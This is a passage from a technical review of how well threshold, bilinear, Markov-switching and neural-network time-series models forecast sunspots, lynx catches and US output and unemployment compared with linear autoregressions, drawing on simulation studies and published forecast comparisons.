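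The square-root forecasts still had to be converted back into sunspot numbers, and squaring is also nonlinear. Moeanaddin (1989), in *Aspects of Non-Linear Time Series Analysis*, found that simply reversing the transformation gave a forecast of 25.6 sunspots for 1987, while the exact expected value was 31.3. He also averaged 1,000 simulated paths, which gave results within 0.3 sunspots of the exact forecast for all eight years.

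### Sunspot forecasts from 1921 to 1979

Moeanaddin, Tong's doctoral student, compared Tong and Lim's threshold model with Subba Rao and Gabr's linear AR(9) and their bilinear model, which had seven product terms. All three had been fitted to data for 1700 to 1920. The period from 1956 to 1979 was a stricter test than 1921 to 1955, because Tong and Lim's data ended in 1955 and neither pair of researchers knew the later values when they fitted their models. The table shows the MSFEs.

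| Years ahead | AR(9), 1921–55 | Threshold, 1921–55 | Bilinear, 1921–55 | AR(9), 1956–79 | Threshold, 1956–79 | Bilinear, 1956–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 154 | 134 | 526 | 428 | 21,123 |
| 2 | 415 | 388 | 338 | 1,049 | 1,096 | 14,651 |
| 3 | 652 | 673 | 570 | 970 | 947 | 592,806 |
| 5 | 771 | 835 | 718 | 618 | 774 | 126,233 |
| 8 | 828 | 1,084 | 833 | 565 | 880 | 140,567 |

In the earlier period, the bilinear model had the lowest errors up to five years ahead. At one year, its MSFE was 30% below that of the AR(9), compared with 19% for the threshold model. These results count against the specificity argument, because two quite different nonlinear forms improved on the linear model, and the better one was not the form associated with this series.

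In the later period the bilinear forecasts were useless. Sunspot numbers had jumped unusually steeply, from 38.0 in 1955 to 141.7 in 1956. Moeanaddin suspected that the 1956 observation had exposed a failure of invertibility, the condition that errors in the estimated shocks die away. One term in the model multiplies last year's shock by −0.0146 times the sunspot number two years earlier. For a sunspot number of 142, that multiplier is about −2, so an error in the estimated shock doubles in size in a year unless the other terms offset it. The model failed because its forecasts were unstable, but it may still have had the right kind of nonlinearity.

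The threshold model remained stable and again lowered the one-year MSFE by 19%. Over 24 forecasts, a gain of this size could easily be luck. If two equally accurate models had errors with a correlation of 0.9, the ratio of their MSFEs would have a standard error of about 18%. The same gain in both periods makes luck less likely, but the evidence is still weak.

The two-year-ahead result for 1956–79 is unclear. The threshold model's MSFE is given as 1,096, but as 952 in Moeanaddin's separate table of forecasts near troughs and peaks, while the AR(9)'s is 1,049. From four years ahead, the linear model was clearly better. The threshold model's delay is three years, so the forecaster knows the regime only up to three years ahead. That may explain some of the deterioration, although in 1921–55 the threshold model was already slightly behind at three years.

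The threshold model had smaller errors than the AR(9) for low sunspot numbers and larger errors for high ones, a difference the averages don't show. For sunspot numbers below the historical mean, the threshold model's MSFE was 102 one year ahead and 41 eight years ahead, compared with 319 and 278 for the AR(9). For numbers above the mean, it was 694 and 1,701, compared with 650 and 820. Moeanaddin labels these figures 1921–1955, but the AR(9) results match those for 1956–79. The averages also imply that the one-year group below the mean contained 11 forecasts for the threshold model and nine for the AR(9), so the comparison does not use exactly the same years.

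Errors at the peaks are much larger, so they largely determine the overall MSFE. A forecaster who cared most about quiet years would have preferred the threshold model at every horizon, including those where its overall MSFE was higher.

Moeanaddin combined the two models' forecasts. He used the threshold forecast when both were below the historical mean, the linear forecast when both were above it, and the average of the two when one was above and the other below. Over 1956–79, this reduced the eight-year MSFE to 407, 28% below that of the AR(9). But he had designed the rule after seeing where each model did well in those same years. On forecasts for 1980 to 1987, all made from 1979, the combination did worse than the AR(9), with an MSFE of 238 compared with 222 for the AR(9) and 254 for the threshold model.

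### Ghaddar and Tong's forecasts for 1980 to 1987

Ghaddar and Tong's forecasts for these years were much better. Their model's exact forecasts for 1981, 1983 and 1986 are 144.0, 65.8 and 19.5 sunspots, and the actual numbers were 140.5, 66.6 and 13.4. Over all eight years, the forecasts and outcomes that Moeanaddin lists imply an MSFE of about 45. Their paper was published in 1981, so Ghaddar and Tong could not have adjusted the model to fit most of the outcomes.

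The AR(9)'s coefficients used no data after 1920, so its 222 is not a fair comparison. Moeanaddin therefore also fitted an AR(9) to the numbers up to 1979, and reported that the threshold forecasts were consistently better by a noticeable margin. But this AR(9) used the original numbers, so some of the threshold model's advantage may have come from taking square roots.

All eight forecasts also start from the same year, near a peak, and cover one decline and the beginning of the next rise. They are strong evidence that the model predicted this part of one cycle well. But Tong and Lim's threshold model, which had a shorter delay and no square roots, did worse than the linear model over the same years. To benefit from a threshold model in 1980, a forecaster would have had to pick the right version of it.

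### Lynx forecasts and the number of models tried

The lynx series that these researchers used has gained no new observations, so every modeller since 1953 could see all 114 values. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article lists more than 20 models fitted between 1953 and 1996. Several used the first 100 years for estimation, which leaves 14 for testing. If 20 models were equally accurate and their errors had correlations of 0.9, the lowest MSFE over those 14 years would typically be about a quarter below the average by chance.

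Subba Rao and Gabr's bilinear model had small one-step errors on the lynx data, but according to the article it failed to reproduce the behaviour of the series. *A Comparative Study of Various Univariate Time Series Models for Canadian Lynx* (Lim, 1987) used simulation to compare models fitted to the data, and threshold models ranked best, according to the article. K. S. Lim, who had developed threshold models with Tong, wrote both the study and the original encyclopedia article.

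Lin and Pourahmadi (1998), in *Nonparametric and non-linear models and data mining in time series*, tried to measure the effect of this searching. A flexible regression method had the smallest estimated error of any model in the literature on the data used to fit it. After they adjusted the estimates for data mining, most of the models were nearly equivalent.

Tong's threshold model, however, did much better out of sample than the flexible method and most of the others. The only model that did about as well had a fixed weight on last year's catch and an unspecified curve for the effect of the catch two years earlier. Since this curve did not have to contain a threshold, its success is stronger evidence for a nonlinear effect at a two-year delay than for two distinct regimes. The test was also less independent than it looks, because researchers had settled on these forms after decades of studying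 the same cycles.

A model based on the biology may do better still. Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue fitted a simple predator-prey model to the first 80 years of the lynx series and predicted the remaining 34, as the statistician Andrew Gelman described in a blog post, *the last word on the canadian lynx series* (2012). Their model's RMSFE was 1,480 lynx, against 1,600 for Tong's threshold model, which had more than twice as many parameters. Its MSFE was therefore 14% lower. Both RMSFEs are about as large as the average catch of 1,538, so neither model predicted the size of the catch precisely.

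### Threshold forecasts for 155 real series

The lynx and sunspot series have unusually regular cycles. Davies and colleagues tested threshold models on a much broader collection of 155 real series, of which they classed 63 as nonlinear. For each of the 63, they fitted a threshold model and a linear autoregression to all but the last three observations, then counted how often the threshold forecast was closer to the outcome.

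The threshold model's forecast was closer to the actual value for 48% of the series one step ahead, 56% two steps ahead and 52% three steps ahead. With 63 series, these percentages would have a standard error of about six points under random guessing, so none differs clearly from 50%. Each series had only one forecast origin, and the count ignores the size of the errors, so a few large gains could have gone unnoticed. Still, a positive test for nonlinearity did not indicate which model would forecast more accurately.

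## Threshold models tested where their form is known to be right

A threshold model may forecast real data badly because the series has no threshold. To rule this out, researchers have generated artificial series from a threshold model and forecast them with both a threshold model and a linear autoregression. In most experiments based on economic series, the true threshold model lowered the one-step MSFE by less than 15%, and most or all of that gain disappeared when the model had to be estimated.

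### A threshold effect worth 5%

Take a threshold model with no intercepts and a slope of 0.3 below zero and 0.9 above it:

yₜ = 0.3 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ ≤ 0, and yₜ = 0.9 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ > 0

On average, a positive value loses a tenth of its size in one period and a negative value loses 70%. This looks like strong nonlinearity. But with a for the lower slope and b for the upper one, the forecast splits into a linear part and a part that depends on the absolute value of y:

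forecast = ((a + b)/2) yₜ₋₁ + ((b − a)/2) |yₜ₋₁| = 0.6 yₜ₋₁ + 0.3 |yₜ₋₁|

After a value of 2, the forecast is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. After −2, it is −1.2 + 0.6 = −0.6.

A linear model can reproduce the first part exactly. To see how much of the second part it misses, treat y as normally distributed with mean zero. The absolute value is then uncorrelated with y itself, so the best a linear model can do is to replace |y| by its average. The variance of |y| is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of the variance of y. This gives an approximation:

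missed variance ≈ ((b − a)/2)² (1 − 2/π) var(y)

In the example, the missed variance is 0.09 × 0.363, or about 0.033, times the variance of y. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of y is 1/(1 − 0.36 − 0.033), or about 1.65, and the missed variance is 0.054. The MSFE is 1 for the true model and 1.054 for the best linear forecast, only about 5% higher.

The series is not really normal with mean zero, because the steeper upper slope raises its mean above zero. Allowing for a positive mean but still assuming a normal distribution gives about 5% again. The variance of y is larger, but y is above zero more often, where a straight line fits well.

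The gain is small because the linear and threshold forecasts differ by much less than the typical shock. For y between −2 and 2, they differ by about 0.3 at most, while the shocks have a standard deviation of 1. The gain also depends on the square of the difference between the slopes, so halving that difference, with slopes of 0.45 and 0.75, would reduce the gain to just over 1%.

Such an effect is easier to detect than to use in forecasting. A forecaster who knew that the threshold was zero and regressed yₜ on yₜ₋₁ and |yₜ₋₁| would need about 75 observations for the coefficient on |yₜ₋₁| to reach two standard errors. Even with known coefficients, it would take about 300 forecasts for the difference between the two models' squared errors to reach two standard errors. A test can therefore clearly reject linearity in a series even when 40 or 100 forecasts show no visible gain from the threshold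 model.

### Fifty simulated threshold series

Davies and colleagues found no clear advantage for threshold models on 63 real series that they classed as nonlinear. They then ran the same comparison on simulated data. They picked 50 stationary models at random, all with a threshold at zero, no intercepts and one slope on each side, as in the example above. They generated 100 observations from each model, and their procedure classed 45 of the 50 series as nonlinear.

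They then removed the estimation error by using the true coefficients for the threshold forecasts and fitting the linear autoregression to 10,000 observations. The table shows how often the threshold forecast was closer to the outcome than the linear one.

| Data and models | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 real series, both models estimated | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| 45 simulated series, both models estimated | 69% | 51% | 58% |
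| 50 long simulated series, true threshold model against an AR(1) | 66% | 48% | 58% |
| The same series, against an AR with up to 20 lags | 62% | 48% | 54% |

The threshold model did better one step ahead on the simulated series than on the real ones, as expected when its form is right. With 50 series, these percentages have a standard error of about seven points, so most of the results for two and three steps are consistent with no advantage. Using the true coefficients did not raise the percentages. Davies and colleagues concluded that a threshold model did not substantially improve forecasts even when that exact model had generated the data.

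They thought their scoring method might be partly responsible. Their forecasts were conditional means, which minimise the average squared error, but they counted how often each forecast had the smaller absolute error. The right forecast for that count is the true conditional median, because no other forecast based on the same information can be closer to the outcome more than half the time. With normal shocks, the mean and median are equal one step ahead but generally differ after that, so at two or three steps a rival forecast can be closer than a correct mean forecast more than half the time.

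To check, they repeated the simulations with median forecasts and three ways of fitting the model. The threshold forecast was closer in 60–71% of series one step ahead, 47–58% two steps ahead and 60–64% three steps ahead. They judged the improvement marginal.

Counting wins also makes small gains hard to detect. In the example with slopes of 0.3 and 0.9, the true model's forecast would be closer only about 54% of the time, and a researcher would need several hundred series to distinguish that from 50%. The higher one-step percentages in the simulations probably come from models whose slopes were much further apart.

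### Series simulated from published threshold models

Slopes picked at random may not resemble those in real data. Clements and Smith instead took threshold models that other researchers had fitted to exchange rates, output, savings, lynx and sunspots, and treated each as the true process. For each model they generated 1,000 series with normally distributed shocks and compared threshold forecasts with those of a linear model estimated on the same series.

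They made the threshold forecasts in two ways. In the known case, the forecaster had the true coefficients, threshold, delay and lags. In the estimated case, the forecaster knew only the number of regimes and had to find the rest by a search like the one used for the lynx data, using Akaike's criterion to choose the lags separately for each regime. The known case slightly favours the threshold model, because the linear model's coefficients were still estimates.

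Clements and Smith reported how much larger the linear model's MSFE was than the threshold model's, which gives a bigger percentage than the equivalent cut in MSFE. For example, their gains of 16% and 21% for US GNP one and two quarters ahead are equivalent to cuts of 14% and 18%. The table shows cuts in MSFE one step ahead, and its last column shows how much estimation raised the threshold model's own MSFE.

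| Simulated series | Linear model | MSFE with the true threshold model | MSFE with an estimated threshold model | Rise due to estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira–dollar rate, weekly change | Random walk | −3% | −1% | 3% |
| Yen–dollar rate, weekly change | Random walk | −4% | −1% | 3% |
| Sterling–dollar rate between the wars, weekly change | AR(3) | −9% | +3% | 13% |
| French franc–mark rate, daily level | AR(3) | −9% | −3% | 6% |
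| US GNP growth, quarterly | AR(2) | −14% | +16% | 35% |
| Change in the UK savings ratio, quarterly | AR(3) | −9% | +23% | 36% |
| UK GDP growth, annual | AR(1) | −6% | +11% | 18% |
| Lynx, annual | AR(4) | −44% | −28% | 27% |
| Sunspots, annual | AR(9) | −28% | −24% | 7% |

For the seven economic and financial series, the true model lowered the MSFE by 3% to 14%. When its parameters were estimated, the largest reduction was 3%, and the MSFE rose for four of the seven series. For the lynx and sunspot series, however, the estimated threshold model still lowered the MSFE of five-year-ahead forecasts by 18% and 21%, respectively.

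Estimation raised the threshold model's MSFE by 27% for the lynx series, more than for UK GDP and not much less than for US GNP. The lynx gain remained after estimation because it was so large to begin with.

Part of the threshold model's gain on the sunspot simulation may come from square roots, which only that model used, as in the comparison for 1980 to 1987. The five-year gain contrasts with the tests on actual sunspot numbers, in which the linear model was better several years ahead. Real sunspots probably don't follow the threshold model closely enough for its longer forecasts to work as well as they do in the simulation.

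In 1990, Diebold and Nason gave four reasons why nonlinear models might not forecast exchange rates better even when tests reject linearity. The nonlinearity may be only in the variance; outliers or structural breaks may have caused the rejections; the nonlinearity in the mean may be too weak to matter; or the researchers may have used the wrong type of model. Clements and Smith pointed out that the design of their own study rules out all of these except weak nonlinearity. Their results add a fifth, estimation error, which turned moderate gains into losses for US GNP and UK savings.

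Clements and Smith also tried nearest-neighbour forecasting, which assumes no particular form. It fits a regression that gives more weight to past episodes resembling the current one. If the specificity argument is right, such a method should forecast better than a linear model. On the simulated economic and financial series, its forecasts were not significantly better. Clements and Smith used only one setting of the method and described it as a rough check, so a better-tuned version might have done more.

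Researchers had selected these threshold models because they fitted well, and a search for the best fit tends to exaggerate the differences between regimes. The gains with known coefficients are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the value of the threshold effects in the real series. The simulations also provide no evidence about whether the real series contain other kinds of nonlinearity that the fitted threshold models missed.

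### Where the estimation error comes from

Under the rule used earlier for bilinear models, each estimated coefficient raises the MSFE by about 1/n of the shock variance. The threshold model for US GNP has two regimes, each with an intercept and five lags, for a total of 12 coefficients. The US data cover roughly 170 quarters, so the rule gives an increase of about 7%, compared with a simulated increase of 35%.

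Most of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from choosing the threshold, the delay and the lags. Clements and Smith examined the US GNP result and found that letting the data determine the number of lags in each regime was particularly harmful. A forecaster who fixed a small number of lags in advance would probably have lost less accuracy, though it is unclear whether any gain would have remained.

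The rare regime does not explain the loss either. The simulated economy was in contraction 24% of the time, and Clements and Smith scored forecasts made in each regime separately. With its true parameters, the threshold model lowered the one-quarter MSFE by 26% in contractions and 8% in expansions. With estimated parameters, it tied with the AR(2) in contractions, but its MSFE was 30% higher than the AR(2)'s in expansions, where it had about three times as much data.

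For some currencies, the threshold model still forecast better in one regime when its parameters had to be estimated. The yen model has three regimes, and only the middle one uses past exchange rate changes to forecast the next. For forecasts made in that regime, the true model lowered the MSFE by 29% and the estimated model by 13%, although the gains across all regimes were only 4% and 1%. For franc–mark forecasts made in the upper regime, the estimated model's MSFE was 25% lower than a random walk's but only 8% lower than an AR(3)'s, so a linear model achieved most of the gain over the random walk.

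The threshold model also predicted the next regime better, at least by one measure. Two quarters ahead, the estimated GNP model correctly forecast 24% of the contractions, against 2% for the AR(2), whose forecasts almost never fell below zero. The threshold model also wrongly forecast a contraction before 9% of the expansions, against 3% for the AR(2). Because expansions were three times as common, it gave slightly more false alarms than correct warnings. A forecaster who cares mainly about not missing a recession might accept that.

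### Regime persistence as a warning sign

Clements and Smith looked for a way to tell in advance whether a threshold model would be useful. They reasoned that if the regimes follow one another at random, with no persistence, a linear model should forecast about as well. Their measure asks whether the simulated series stay in a regime for longer, or less long, than a linear model would imply:

1. Generate a series from the threshold model and record how often it is in a given regime for two periods in a row.
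2. Build a linear autoregression whose coefficients are averages of those in the regimes, weighted by the share of time spent in each.
3. Simulate many series from this autoregression and record the same frequency, using the same threshold to define the regimes.
4. Check whether the frequency in the threshold series falls outside the middle 95% of the frequencies in the linear series.
5. Repeat for many threshold series and report how often this happens.

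If the process is linear, this will happen about 5% of the time. In the regime where it happened most often, the rate was 69% for the lynx and 73% for sunspots, the two series with large gains that remained after estimation. The rate was 21% for US GNP, 22% for the lira and 12% for the yen.

Two series did not fit this ranking. The persistence measure was 53% for UK GDP, but the true threshold model lowered the MSFE by only 6%, and estimating the parameters turned that gain into a loss. For the franc–mark rate, the measure was below 1%, yet the true model lowered the MSFE by 9%. Clements and Smith accepted that regime persistence was only one of the factors determining the gain.

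The example with slopes of 0.3 and 0.9 shows how the measure can mislead. In trials of this model, Clements and Smith rejected the linear explanation in about 95% of series of 200 observations using the measure, yet the potential forecasting gain is only about 5%. When they counted how often the series stayed in either regime, without separating the two, the rejection rate fell to 10%. This suggests that the measure mostly reflected the larger share of time spent above zero, rather than unusual persistence overall.

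### How strong the nonlinearity has to be

Another measure of the nonlinearity's strength is how clearly a test rejects linearity. In *On SETAR Non-linearity and Forecasting*, Clements, Franses and Smith (1999) simulated one linear process and six threshold processes and applied Bruce Hansen's linearity test to the first 100 observations of each series. The test's p-value is the probability of finding at least this much apparent nonlinearity in a linear series. They then made 100 or 200 one-step forecasts, reselecting and re-estimating the models before each one.

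They compared the forecasts with two kinds of test. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the threshold model's MSFE is significantly lower. A forecast encompassing test regresses the linear model's errors on the difference between the two forecasts to check whether the threshold forecast contains useful information that the linear forecast lacks. The table shows how often each test favoured the threshold model at the 5% level for four of the processes.

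| Process | Average p-value of the linearity test | Lower MSFE, 100 forecasts | Lower MSFE, 200 forecasts | Useful information, 100 forecasts | Useful information, 200 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, slope 0.3 | 0.48 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| Slopes −0.3 and 0.3, larger shocks in the upper regime | 0.23 | 12% | 19% | 45% | 65% |
| Slopes −0.7 and 0.3, equal shocks | 0.09 | 21% | 39% | 75% | 95% |
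| Slopes −0.7 and 0.3, larger shocks in the upper regime | 0.05 | 44% | 74% | 93% | 100% |

The process in the third row has a bigger gap between its slopes than the earlier example, and by the approximate formula, its potential gain is roughly 10%. But a researcher with 100 forecasts would have found a significantly lower MSFE only about one time in five. Frequent significant reductions and an average p-value near 0.05 occurred together only with 200 forecasts, or 50 years of quarterly data on top of the 25 years needed to start.

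The encompassing test was much more successful on the same forecasts. This fits the earlier calculation for slopes of 0.3 and 0.9, in which the nonlinear term was much easier to detect than the reduction in MSFE. In the simulated data, the threshold forecasts usually contained extra information, but too little to make a reliable difference to the MSFE. Clements and colleagues found the same when they simulated data from a threshold model of US GNP. The Diebold–Mariano test favoured the threshold model in 27% of the samples, while the encompassing test detected useful information in its forecasts in 83%.

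A threshold model might still describe the uncertainty around a forecast better than a linear model, especially when shocks are larger in one regime. But with 200 forecasts, tests rejected the linear model's forecast intervals in at most about a quarter of the samples.

### Regimes that the forecaster cannot observe

In a threshold model with a delay of one period, the latest observation determines the next period's regime, whereas a forecaster using a Markov-switching model has to estimate the current regime and never knows the next one. *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models* (Bessec and Bouabdallah, 2005) uses simulations to measure how much this uncertainty affects forecasts.

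They chose coefficients close to James Hamilton's 1989 estimates for US GNP growth, with an intercept or mean of 1 in one regime and −1 in the other. The gap between the regimes was nearly three standard deviations of the shock or more. For each version of the model, they generated 2,000 series of 200 observations and forecast the last 40 observations of each series with both a Markov-switching model and a linear autoregression.

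Although the Markov-switching model had the right form, it lowered the average absolute error by at most 12% and the RMSFE by at most 7%. The gains were largest one step ahead and almost zero after six to eight steps. They were bigger when the regimes lasted longer.

Bessec and Bouabdallah then split the forecast error into four parts. Errors in identifying the current regime were negligible, and errors in the estimated coefficients made up 10–15% of the total. The new shock was the largest part one step ahead, but at longer horizons the largest part was the failure to predict future regime changes, at 40–65%.

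Estimation error was less damaging here than in Clements and Smith's simulations for US GNP. One likely reason is that Bessec and Bouabdallah's forecaster already knew the number of lags and which coefficients changed between regimes, and so had much less to search for.

A forecaster can also lose to a simple benchmark by treating an uncertain regime as certain. Dacco and Satchell showed in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999) that forecasts based on the true regime-switching model can have a higher MSFE than a random walk. Suppose exchange rate changes average 1 in one regime and −1 in the other, and the regimes are equally common. A random walk with drift always forecasts the overall average, zero, so the regime differences add 1 to its MSFE. A forecaster who picks the likelier regime and forecasts its average misses the true regime's average by 2 whenever the choice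 is wrong. If this happens 30% of the time, the regime differences add 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the MSFE.

The forecaster can avoid this loss by weighting the two averages by their probabilities. With a 70% chance of the first regime, the forecast is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the regime differences add 0.84 to the expected squared error. This forecast beats the random walk, but the gain is small relative to the variance of the shocks if that variance is large, as it usually is for exchange rates.

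### When a wrong linear model wins

Rare changes of regime create a different problem. In a 2002 experiment that Kock and Teräsvirta describe, Stefan Lundbergh and Teräsvirta generated one million observations from a smooth transition model:

yₜ = −0.19 + 0.38 G(yₜ₋₁) + 0.9 yₜ₋₁ + 0.4 εₜ

G is the logistic curve G(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−10y)), which rises from 0 to 1 as y goes from negative to positive. The series fluctuates around −0.19/0.1 = −1.9 when G is 0 and around 0.19/0.1 = 1.9 when G is 1. It seldom moves between these levels.

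Lundbergh and Teräsvirta picked the 6,282 observations at which G changed by more than 0.2, fewer than 1% of the total, because a nonlinear model should be most useful there. For each one, they estimated a smooth transition model on the 1,000 observations up to that point and forecast the next 20 periods. They compared these forecasts with those from an AR(1) fitted to the changes in the series, a linear model that is wrong for these data because it has no fixed levels to return to.

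The smooth transition model was more accurate when its coefficients were known. It lost this advantage for forecasts more than 13 periods ahead when the coefficients were estimated, even though the model had the right form, the estimates used 1,000 observations and the forecast origins were favourable.

Small errors in the coefficients can grow into large forecast errors at long horizons. If the estimated slope is 0.88 instead of 0.9 and the other coefficients are correct, the forecast after one period hardly changes, but the upper level falls from 1.9 to 0.19/0.12, or about 1.6. The linear model avoids this error because its forecasts start from the latest value and stay close to it. Kock and Teräsvirta explain its success with Michael Clements and David Hendry's argument that models of changes adapt quickly after a series shifts to a new level.

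### Strong nonlinearity in a simulated sunspot series

Flexible methods can produce large gains when the nonlinearity is strong and the series is long. Kock and Teräsvirta simulated 100 series of 600 observations each from a neural network that Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues had fitted to the square roots of the sunspot numbers. The network adds two S-shaped curves, called hidden units, to a linear autoregression. One is so steep that it works almost like a threshold.

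To forecast these series, they built new networks from a pool of 1,002 candidate hidden units, using two automatic selection programs, QuickNet and Autometrics. QuickNet only adds units, while Autometrics can also remove them. The linear benchmark was an AR(10).

One year ahead, the linear model's MSFE was 78% higher than the true model's. The networks chosen by QuickNet had an MSFE 36% higher than the true model's, and those chosen by Autometrics only 5% higher, so their MSFEs were 24% and 41% lower than the linear model's. These gains are similar to those of the estimated threshold models on the simulated sunspot and lynx series, which were also strongly nonlinear.

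The pool included the two hidden units used to generate the series, an advantage that a forecaster with real data would not have. The simulated series were also about twice as long as the actual sunspot record. The results therefore show how much a flexible method can gain when its candidates include the correct units, which are much easier to pick from a list than to find from scratch.

Even then, a few forecasts exploded when Kock and Teräsvirta fed one-year forecasts back into the networks to forecast five years ahead. QuickNet's RMSFE was 181 times that of the true model, and Autometrics' was 3.5 times. Networks fitted directly to the value five years ahead avoided the problem and had an MSFE about 25% lower than that of the equivalent linear model.

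Kock and Teräsvirta also tried a filter that replaced any extreme forecast with the latest observed value. The filter stopped the explosive forecasts, but the latest value is a poor forecast for a series halfway through an 11-year cycle. Both kinds of network forecast less accurately five years ahead with the filter than the linear model did without it.

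## Regime-switching forecasts of US output and unemployment

US recessions are shorter than expansions, and unemployment rises faster than it falls. Economists therefore expected threshold and Markov-switching models to forecast output and unemployment better than linear autoregressions. On average the gains were small. They were larger in recessions, but recessions are so rare that it is hard to tell whether those gains are real.

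### Are short recessions a sign of nonlinearity?

James Hamilton's 1989 model of US output became the standard Markov-switching model. In it, average growth is positive in one regime and negative in the other. Potter (1999) writes in *Nonlinear Time Series Modelling* that Hamilton set out to model long swings in growth but instead found switches that matched the business cycle.

The length of recessions is weak evidence for a regime-switching model, because a linear model can also produce long expansions and short contractions. Clements and colleagues cite work by Adrian Pagan and Don Harding in which a random walk with drift reproduced the length and depth of both reasonably well. Suppose quarterly growth is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.8% and a standard deviation of 1 point. Output then falls in 21% of quarters, with falls lasting 1.3 quarters on average and rises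 lasting 4.7. The steep rises and slow declines in unemployment are harder to reproduce using a linear model with normal shocks.

### Output forecasts made in recessions and expansions

George Tiao and Ruey Tsay's *Some advances in non-linear and adaptive modelling in time-series* (1994) tested a two-regime threshold model on quarterly growth in US gross national product (GNP). Clements and Smith report that the model's largest overall gain over an AR(2) was 6%, for forecasts three quarters ahead. When Tiao and Tsay grouped the forecasts by the regime in which they were made, the gain was as high as 15% for those made in the recession regime.

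About 78% of the quarters were expansions, so the coefficients of a linear model fitted to all the data mainly describe expansions. The linear model's forecasts in expansions are therefore close to those of the threshold model, but it applies the same coefficients in recessions.

A regime-switching model should improve forecasts much more in recessions than in expansions. Suppose, as a simplification, that the right forecast is one fixed number in expansions and another in recessions, while the linear model always forecasts their weighted average. That average misses the expansion number by 22% of the gap between the two and the recession number by 78%, so the squared miss is more than 12 times as large in recessions. If the gap is half the standard deviation of the shocks, the correct model lowers the MSFE by 13% in recessions, 1% in expansions and 4% overall.

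These figures are close to Tiao and Tsay's, so a small overall gain doesn't mean that the threshold model has the wrong form. Even a model with the right form can improve forecasts only slightly when the regimes differ by less than a typical shock and one of them is rare. Estimation error can then eliminate that small gain, as it did in Clements and Smith's simulations of GNP.

Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, compared Hamilton's model, a threshold model and a linear autoregression on actual GNP. He estimated all three on data up to 1984 and forecast growth from 1985 to mid-1996, up to eight quarters ahead. The linear model forecast best overall, by a small margin. The test period contained only one recession, in 1990–91.

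Krolzig suspected that the economy had changed after the estimation period. US growth became less volatile around 1984, and other researchers had found that Hamilton's two regimes didn't match the business cycle in later data. He therefore tried a model with a third regime, for rapid growth after recessions, and a different shock variance in each regime. It tracked output after the 1990–91 recession much better than a linear model. He called the improvement "striking" but showed it only in charts. The case for a third regime also rested partly on data that a forecaster in 1990 didn't have.

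### Unemployment forecasts

Montgomery, Zarnowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Forecasting the US unemployment rate*, compared linear and nonlinear forecasts separately for expansions and contractions. Threshold and Markov-switching models beat the linear benchmark only when unemployment was rising fast. Xiao, Chen and Guerard (2022), in *Forecasting the U.S. Unemployment Rate*, put the largest reduction in forecast errors at 28%.

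Montgomery and colleagues also used new claims for unemployment benefits as a leading indicator, updated their quarterly forecasts with monthly data, and combined the nonlinear forecasts with the consensus of professional forecasters. Nonlinearity therefore doesn't account for all of the significant improvements they report over existing methods.

*Forecasting Asymmetric Unemployment Rates* (Rothman, 1998) found that several nonlinear models forecast quarterly unemployment better than a linear one, but the results depended on whether Rothman first transformed the series to make it stationary. That decision, which is unrelated to regimes, can evidently matter as much as the choice between a linear and a nonlinear model.

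These studies give the specificity argument mixed support. Threshold and Markov-switching models represent regimes differently, yet both helped in contractions, so the exact form can't have been decisive. But in *Superior Forecasts of the U.S. Unemployment Rate Using a Nonparametric Method*, Amos Golan and Jeffrey Perloff did better than traditional time-series models with a method that assumes no form and looks for past episodes that resemble the present one. If its advantage came from flexibility, the traditional models missed useful information in the same past values.

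### Why a Markov-switching forecast can be almost linear

Clements and Krolzig (1998), in *A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models*, explain more precisely why the gains for output were small. They found that the regimes in US growth fade at almost the same rate as other movements in growth, so a linear model gives nearly the same forecast as the Markov-switching model, even if the regimes are real.

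The derivation is easiest with one lag. Let μ₁ be average growth in expansions, μ₂ average growth in recessions and μ the overall average. Growth is the regime's average plus a deviation:

yₜ = μ(sₜ) + zₜ, with zₜ = α zₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here sₜ is the regime in quarter t, and the deviation zₜ shrinks by a factor α each quarter apart from new shocks. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Let p₁₁ and p₂₂ be the probabilities that an expansion and a recession continue for another quarter. Let P be the probability that the economy is in recession now, and π the share of time it spends in recession.
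2. The gap between P and π shrinks each quarter by a factor ρ = p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1, which measures how persistent the regimes are. The probability of recession h quarters ahead is therefore π + ρʰ(P − π), and the expected regime average is μ + (μ₂ − μ₁)ρʰ(P − π).
3. The best estimate of the current deviation is current growth minus the average expected for the current regime, or yₜ − μ − (μ₂ − μ₁)(P − π). After h quarters, a fraction αʰ of it remains.
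4. Adding the two parts gives the forecast:

forecast = μ + αʰ(yₜ − μ) + (μ₂ − μ₁)(ρʰ − αʰ)(P − π)

The first two terms together give the AR(1) forecast. Only the last term uses the regimes, and it is zero if ρ equals α, however far apart the two growth rates are.

Clements and Krolzig estimated ρ at 0.65. Because their model had more than one lag, they replaced α with the largest root of its autoregressive part, which was 0.64. Suppose an expansion continues with probability 0.93 and a recession with probability 0.72, which gives a ρ of 0.65. Recessions then last 3.6 quarters on average, and the economy spends 20% of its time in them. Suppose also that growth is 1.5 points lower in recessions and that the forecaster is certain the economy is in one. The last term is then −1.5 × 0.01 × 0.8, which lowers the forecast for the next quarter by 0.012 points. Two quarters ahead, it lowers the forecast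 by 0.015 points.

Growth in a recession is already low, and the linear model predicts that 64% of the shortfall will remain next quarter. Knowing that a recession caused the shortfall raises that to about 65%. If the regimes were more persistent, with ρ = 0.9, the same term would lower the two-quarter forecast by 0.48 points.

The values 0.65 and 0.64 are so close partly by luck, because the estimate of ρ depends on a handful of recessions. With 130 quarters, 26 of them in recession, that estimate would have a standard error of about 0.09 even if the forecaster could observe the regimes. But raising ρ by 0.09 would change the one-quarter forecast by only about 0.12 points.

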